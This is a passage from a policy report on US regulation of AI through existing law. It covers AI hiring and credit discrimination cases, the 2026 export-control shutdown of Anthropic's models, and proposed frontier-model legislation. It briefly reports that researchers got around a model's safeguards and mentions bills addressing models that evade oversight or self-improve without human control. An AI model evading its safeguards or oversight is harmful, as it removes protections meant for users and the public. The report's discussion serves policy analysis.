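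None of these rulings establishes that Workday's tools discriminate. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and preliminary certification requires only that the applicants' situations look similar enough. Workday can try to break up the group after both sides exchange evidence. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the software disadvantaged older people, and Workday can then defend the factors it used. More than three years after Mobley sued, his central claim had not gone to trial.

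### The retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley's agent theory in a court brief in April 2024. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that he directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

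Trump argued that disparate-impact theory presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups, even when nobody intended it and everyone had the same opportunity. He said employers must therefore consider race and balance their numbers to avoid lawsuits, which he considered a form of discrimination. Some judges share this long-standing worry about defensive quotas. But unequal numbers alone do not decide a Title VII case, because an employer can defend a practice that is related to the job and necessary for the business.

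Critics, including the National Consumer Law Center, answer that disparate impact catches discrimination that nobody admits to or even notices. This argument is especially strong for AI because a model has no motive for a plaintiff to prove.

The agencies made several changes:

- **The EEOC** took its guidance on AI and hiring off its website in January 2025. That September it told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints.
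- **The Justice Department** repealed its disparate impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in December 2025. Title VI applies to organizations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities.
- **The CFPB**, as already described, withdrew its circulars on AI and credit and removed the effects test from its credit rules.

Title VII's disparate impact provisions remain law even if a president decides that federal agencies won't bring cases under them, and workers whose complaints the EEOC closes can still sue. Trump's order did not bind Judge Lin, who certified the Workday collective about three weeks after he signed it.

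The CFPB's credit rule is a bigger change than a decision not to enforce, because the agency rewrote the regulation that private plaintiffs had relied on. A later administration would have to go through rulemaking again to restore the old version. However, judges owe no deference to the CFPB's new reading of ECOA under *Loper Bright*, the same decision Workday cited against disparate impact.

States can also enforce existing law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that its AI underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because the model considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The case closely resembles the refused-loan example, and Campbell obtained the settlement while federal agencies were abandoning the legal theory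 she relied on.

State cases and private suits replace only part of what the federal agencies did. The EEOC can demand records before anyone goes to court, at no cost to the worker. An applicant without the EEOC's help has to find a lawyer and wait, and residents of states with weaker laws have fewer legal options.

### Export controls on frontier models

The government's most forceful use of existing law against AI had nothing to do with consumer protection or civil rights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Events moved quickly:

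- **June 2:** Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. He expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.
- **June 9:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in cyber defense. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.
- **June 12:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.
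- **June 26:** Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.
- **June 30:** Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The government had taken a commercial AI product off the market worldwide within hours, without a new statute or a hearing. The AI Now Institute had wanted a regulator with that kind of leverage. The Commerce Department already had a tool for this, the "is informed" letter, which lets it immediately impose a license requirement on one company. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

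It is doubtful that the law allowed an order as broad as Lutnick's, which applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian using the model for office work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

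It is also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

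Commerce could argue that access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, a technique known as distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can also sometimes reconstruct source code from an ordinary finished program, but the regulations do not treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggested that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. He considered the authority plausible on its face, but he was writing before the letter became public, and the letter targeted the models rather than particular outputs.

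Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled the matter, so Commerce could try the same thing again.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Export law offered no standard for judging this dispute, because Congress did not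 write it to determine how safe a model must be for public use.

The episode also changed how other companies behaved. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a framework is voluntary "in name only" when the government has just punished a company outside it. The think tank often opposes Trump, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly calls the directive the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed.

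By October the administration had still not published its framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. The senators had asked committees for something similar in May 2024.

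## What Congress did about the gaps

After the roadmap came out, researchers and auditors identified several gaps in existing law, including some that only Congress could close. Congress passed one notable law on an AI harm, the spread of intimate deepfakes. By late 2026, leading members of both parties were working on powers over frontier models that no existing statute grants.

### Gap analyses

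The most hopeful account of existing law is *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, which the Center for American Progress published in June 2024 with Governing for Impact, a progressive policy group. The researchers searched the statutes of a sample of agencies for powers that could apply to AI. In *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, Phillips and Conner list 11 such powers for finance alone, though they say each recommendation needs further vetting.

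Phillips and Conner point to a gap between government and private lenders. In a March 2024 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to presume that AI affects people's rights if it helps to allocate loans or score credit, and to take precautions such as impact assessments. The memo did not bind banks, but Phillips and Conner suggested that the same precautions could work there too, under powers regulators already had. If they were right, Congress did not need to pass a new law to close this gap, but regulators still had to act. In 2025 the CFPB instead withdrew its circulars on AI and credit.

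CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* also favors using existing powers first, at least in the near term, and describes a process for finding where they fall short.

The House's own bipartisan task force on AI reported in December 2024. Its members consulted outside experts, took one policy area at a time, and asked whether AI had created a new problem or existing law already dealt with it. Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair, called AI "already largely regulated" and thought it "foolish to assume we know enough about AI to pass one big bill". The task force still found gaps, such as Americans' limited recourse for many privacy harms. The roadmap had supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, but Congress has not passed one.

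The clearest gap appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in financial services by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO interviewed seven financial regulators, as well as lenders, technology providers and consumer groups, and compared the regulators' guidance on managing models with the government's leading practices for AI. GAO began the work in November 2023 under a standing requirement to review financial regulation every year, so the roadmap did not prompt it.

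The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) lacked two tools that the main bank regulators have. Its guidance on managing models dated from 2016 and covered only models of interest rate risk, although credit unions also use models to approve loans and detect fraud. It also had no authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, whereas bank regulators can examine certain outsourced services as if the bank performed them itself.

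The missing authority matters if the lender that refused the loan was a credit union. Credit unions typically buy AI because they can't afford to develop it, and the NCUA could question the credit union but could not examine the company that built the model. Even with that authority, a regulator may not get good evidence. The regulator of national banks reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023, and GAO reports that the banks provided limited information on their efforts to check for bias.

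GAO had asked Congress in 2015 to consider giving the NCUA this authority. According to FedScoop's *National Credit Union’s AI regulatory oversight is limited in guidance, authority*, NCUA chairman Kyle Hauptman warned that the authority might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions.

In September 2026, Representative Bill Foster proposed giving financial regulators more authority over tech providers in the *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026*. An earlier version had cleared a House committee but never got a floor vote, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*. The Defense Credit Union Council, a trade group, objected that Congress should first "identify the specific regulatory gap". GAO had identified one eleven years earlier, though the council fairly pointed out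 that Foster's bill goes beyond cybersecurity, the problem he emphasized.

The NCUA could have fixed its guidance without Congress, but it launched a web page of AI resources instead. GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the government could track and license advanced AI without new legislation. Its short answer was "no". It ranked existing powers by likely usefulness, deliberately including some long shots, and put the Defense Production Act first. The Biden administration had used this Korean War statute to make developers report safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025.

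Bullock and colleagues thought new uses of export controls were likely soon, and the Commerce Department used them in a new way in June 2026. But they also noted that export rules generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restrictions. The government therefore cannot easily use the rules to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download. Congress has not closed this gap.

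### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Working Group had supported considering legislation on intimate images shared without consent and on other harmful deepfakes. In this case Congress did act.

Earlier federal law left victims with few options. A 2022 statute let people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, but it did not clearly cover fabricated ones. No general federal crime covered publishing such images of adults. Most states had criminal laws on the subject, but legislators had written many with real photographs in mind. Federal law also generally shielded websites from liability for what their users posted, so victims often could not force a site to remove an image.

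Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it expressly covers AI-generated forgeries as well as real images. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process and must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal requirement.

This law is a good example of how the existing-law approach is supposed to work. Legislators found a specific harm that older statutes didn't cover, wrote a narrow law against it, and left enforcement to prosecutors and an existing agency. There is no good evidence that the roadmap led to the law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, a month after the roadmap, and teenage victims of deepfakes campaigned for it.

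The Act has gaps of its own. It punishes people who publish the images but does not regulate the companies whose tools make them. It also gives victims no new right to sue, though the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would create one. Civil liberties groups object that platforms may delete lawful material to meet the 48-hour deadline.

Few other laws have followed. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only one enacted as of June 2026. Congress has also put AI provisions into its annual defense bills, but these mostly concern the military.

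Two bills are more relevant to the borrower who was refused a loan. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would protect people from algorithmic discrimination and let them sue. The AI LEAD Act would make developers and deployers liable for harm their systems cause, which could help when a software company supplies the system but doesn't refuse the loan itself. Steptoe lists both bills as introduced, with no further progress.

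Schumer had said committees could produce bipartisan bills in time to pass by the end of 2024. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law almost five months after that, and by then his party had lost its Senate majority.

### The search for laws that hinder AI

The senators also wanted to know where existing law hinders AI innovation, so their roadmap supported a report by the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, on the federal statutes and regulations that affect it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill with a similar requirement in July 2024, but the bill did not become law.

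In September 2025, without waiting for Congress, the Trump administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked businesses and the public to identify federal rules that hinder the development or use of AI. The senators had supported a review by GAO, whose auditors could have weighed the burden of each rule against its purpose. A public request is likely to attract the people who most want a rule changed.

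The International Center for Law & Economics, which had argued for "strategic forbearance", asked agencies to use waivers and pilot programs more. It also wanted the White House budget office to coordinate guidance on how existing statutes apply to AI. Supporters of stronger enforcement could agree with that request, especially after the CFPB and the EEOC had withdrawn such guidance earlier that year.

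The search for burdens soon had at least one result, as the FTC reviewed the Rytr order and set it aside. The agency was following the White House's AI Action Plan, which had also called for the public request.

### Proposals for powers over frontier models

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations for federal AI legislation. It advised Congress to rely on industry standards and existing regulators with expertise in their fields, rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. This is a stricter version of the roadmap's existing-law approach, which left open whether to create a new regulator.

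Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main duties, which apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining

- whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage,
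- how they protect the model's weights from theft,
- how they respond to serious safety incidents, and
- how they manage risks from their own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The draft also includes standards for audits and whistleblower protection, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. It departs from the existing-law approach for the largest developers, because consumer protection and civil rights laws do not require a company to plan for a catastrophe. It would change much less for a lender or an employer that uses AI. Obernolte's earlier view that AI is largely regulated is compatible with his draft if he meant the uses of AI and not the development of frontier models.

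Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were discussing a draft that would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

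This proposal departs furthest from existing law, since it would give the government a power like the one it had sought in export controls that June. A statute could at least specify what counts as unsafe and who decides. But by mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still debating how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" risks. That focus goes beyond the laws on lending, hiring and consumer protection that the roadmap emphasized. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. That plan is closer to the existing-law approach because it would strengthen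 a familiar remedy and might not require a new regulator.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill in September. But Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members of each party disagreed among themselves.

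Many of the disputes were about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In his March 2026 framework, he asked Congress to preempt many of them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is narrower. For three years, it would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. It would make the standards in frontier safety laws from California, New York and Illinois federal, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Supporters of preemption want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson of Americans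 for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that the House draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". His objection is stronger because Congress has been so slow to fill gaps itself. A short federal law that displaces broader state laws could leave people less protected than before.

### The dispute over a Senate AI committee

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland then challenged Schumer for Senate majority leader, and AI became an issue in the contest.

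On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that "the U.S. Senate is acting too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He called for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI systems, address cyber and biological risks, and hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance without human control. To help the Senate keep up, he proposed a select committee on AI that would complement the existing committees. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

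Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that he also promised to advance bipartisan bills and strengthen oversight by existing committees. He wants legislation to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. His plan keeps the roadmap's reliance on committees but would add duties well beyond existing law. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

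The Working Group had left the gaps to the existing committees. A permanent panel could follow up on gaps such as the NCUA's, but select and joint committees often can only investigate and recommend. Unless Congress gave the panel the power to send bills to the floor, it would still depend on the existing committees to write them and on the majority leader to schedule a vote.
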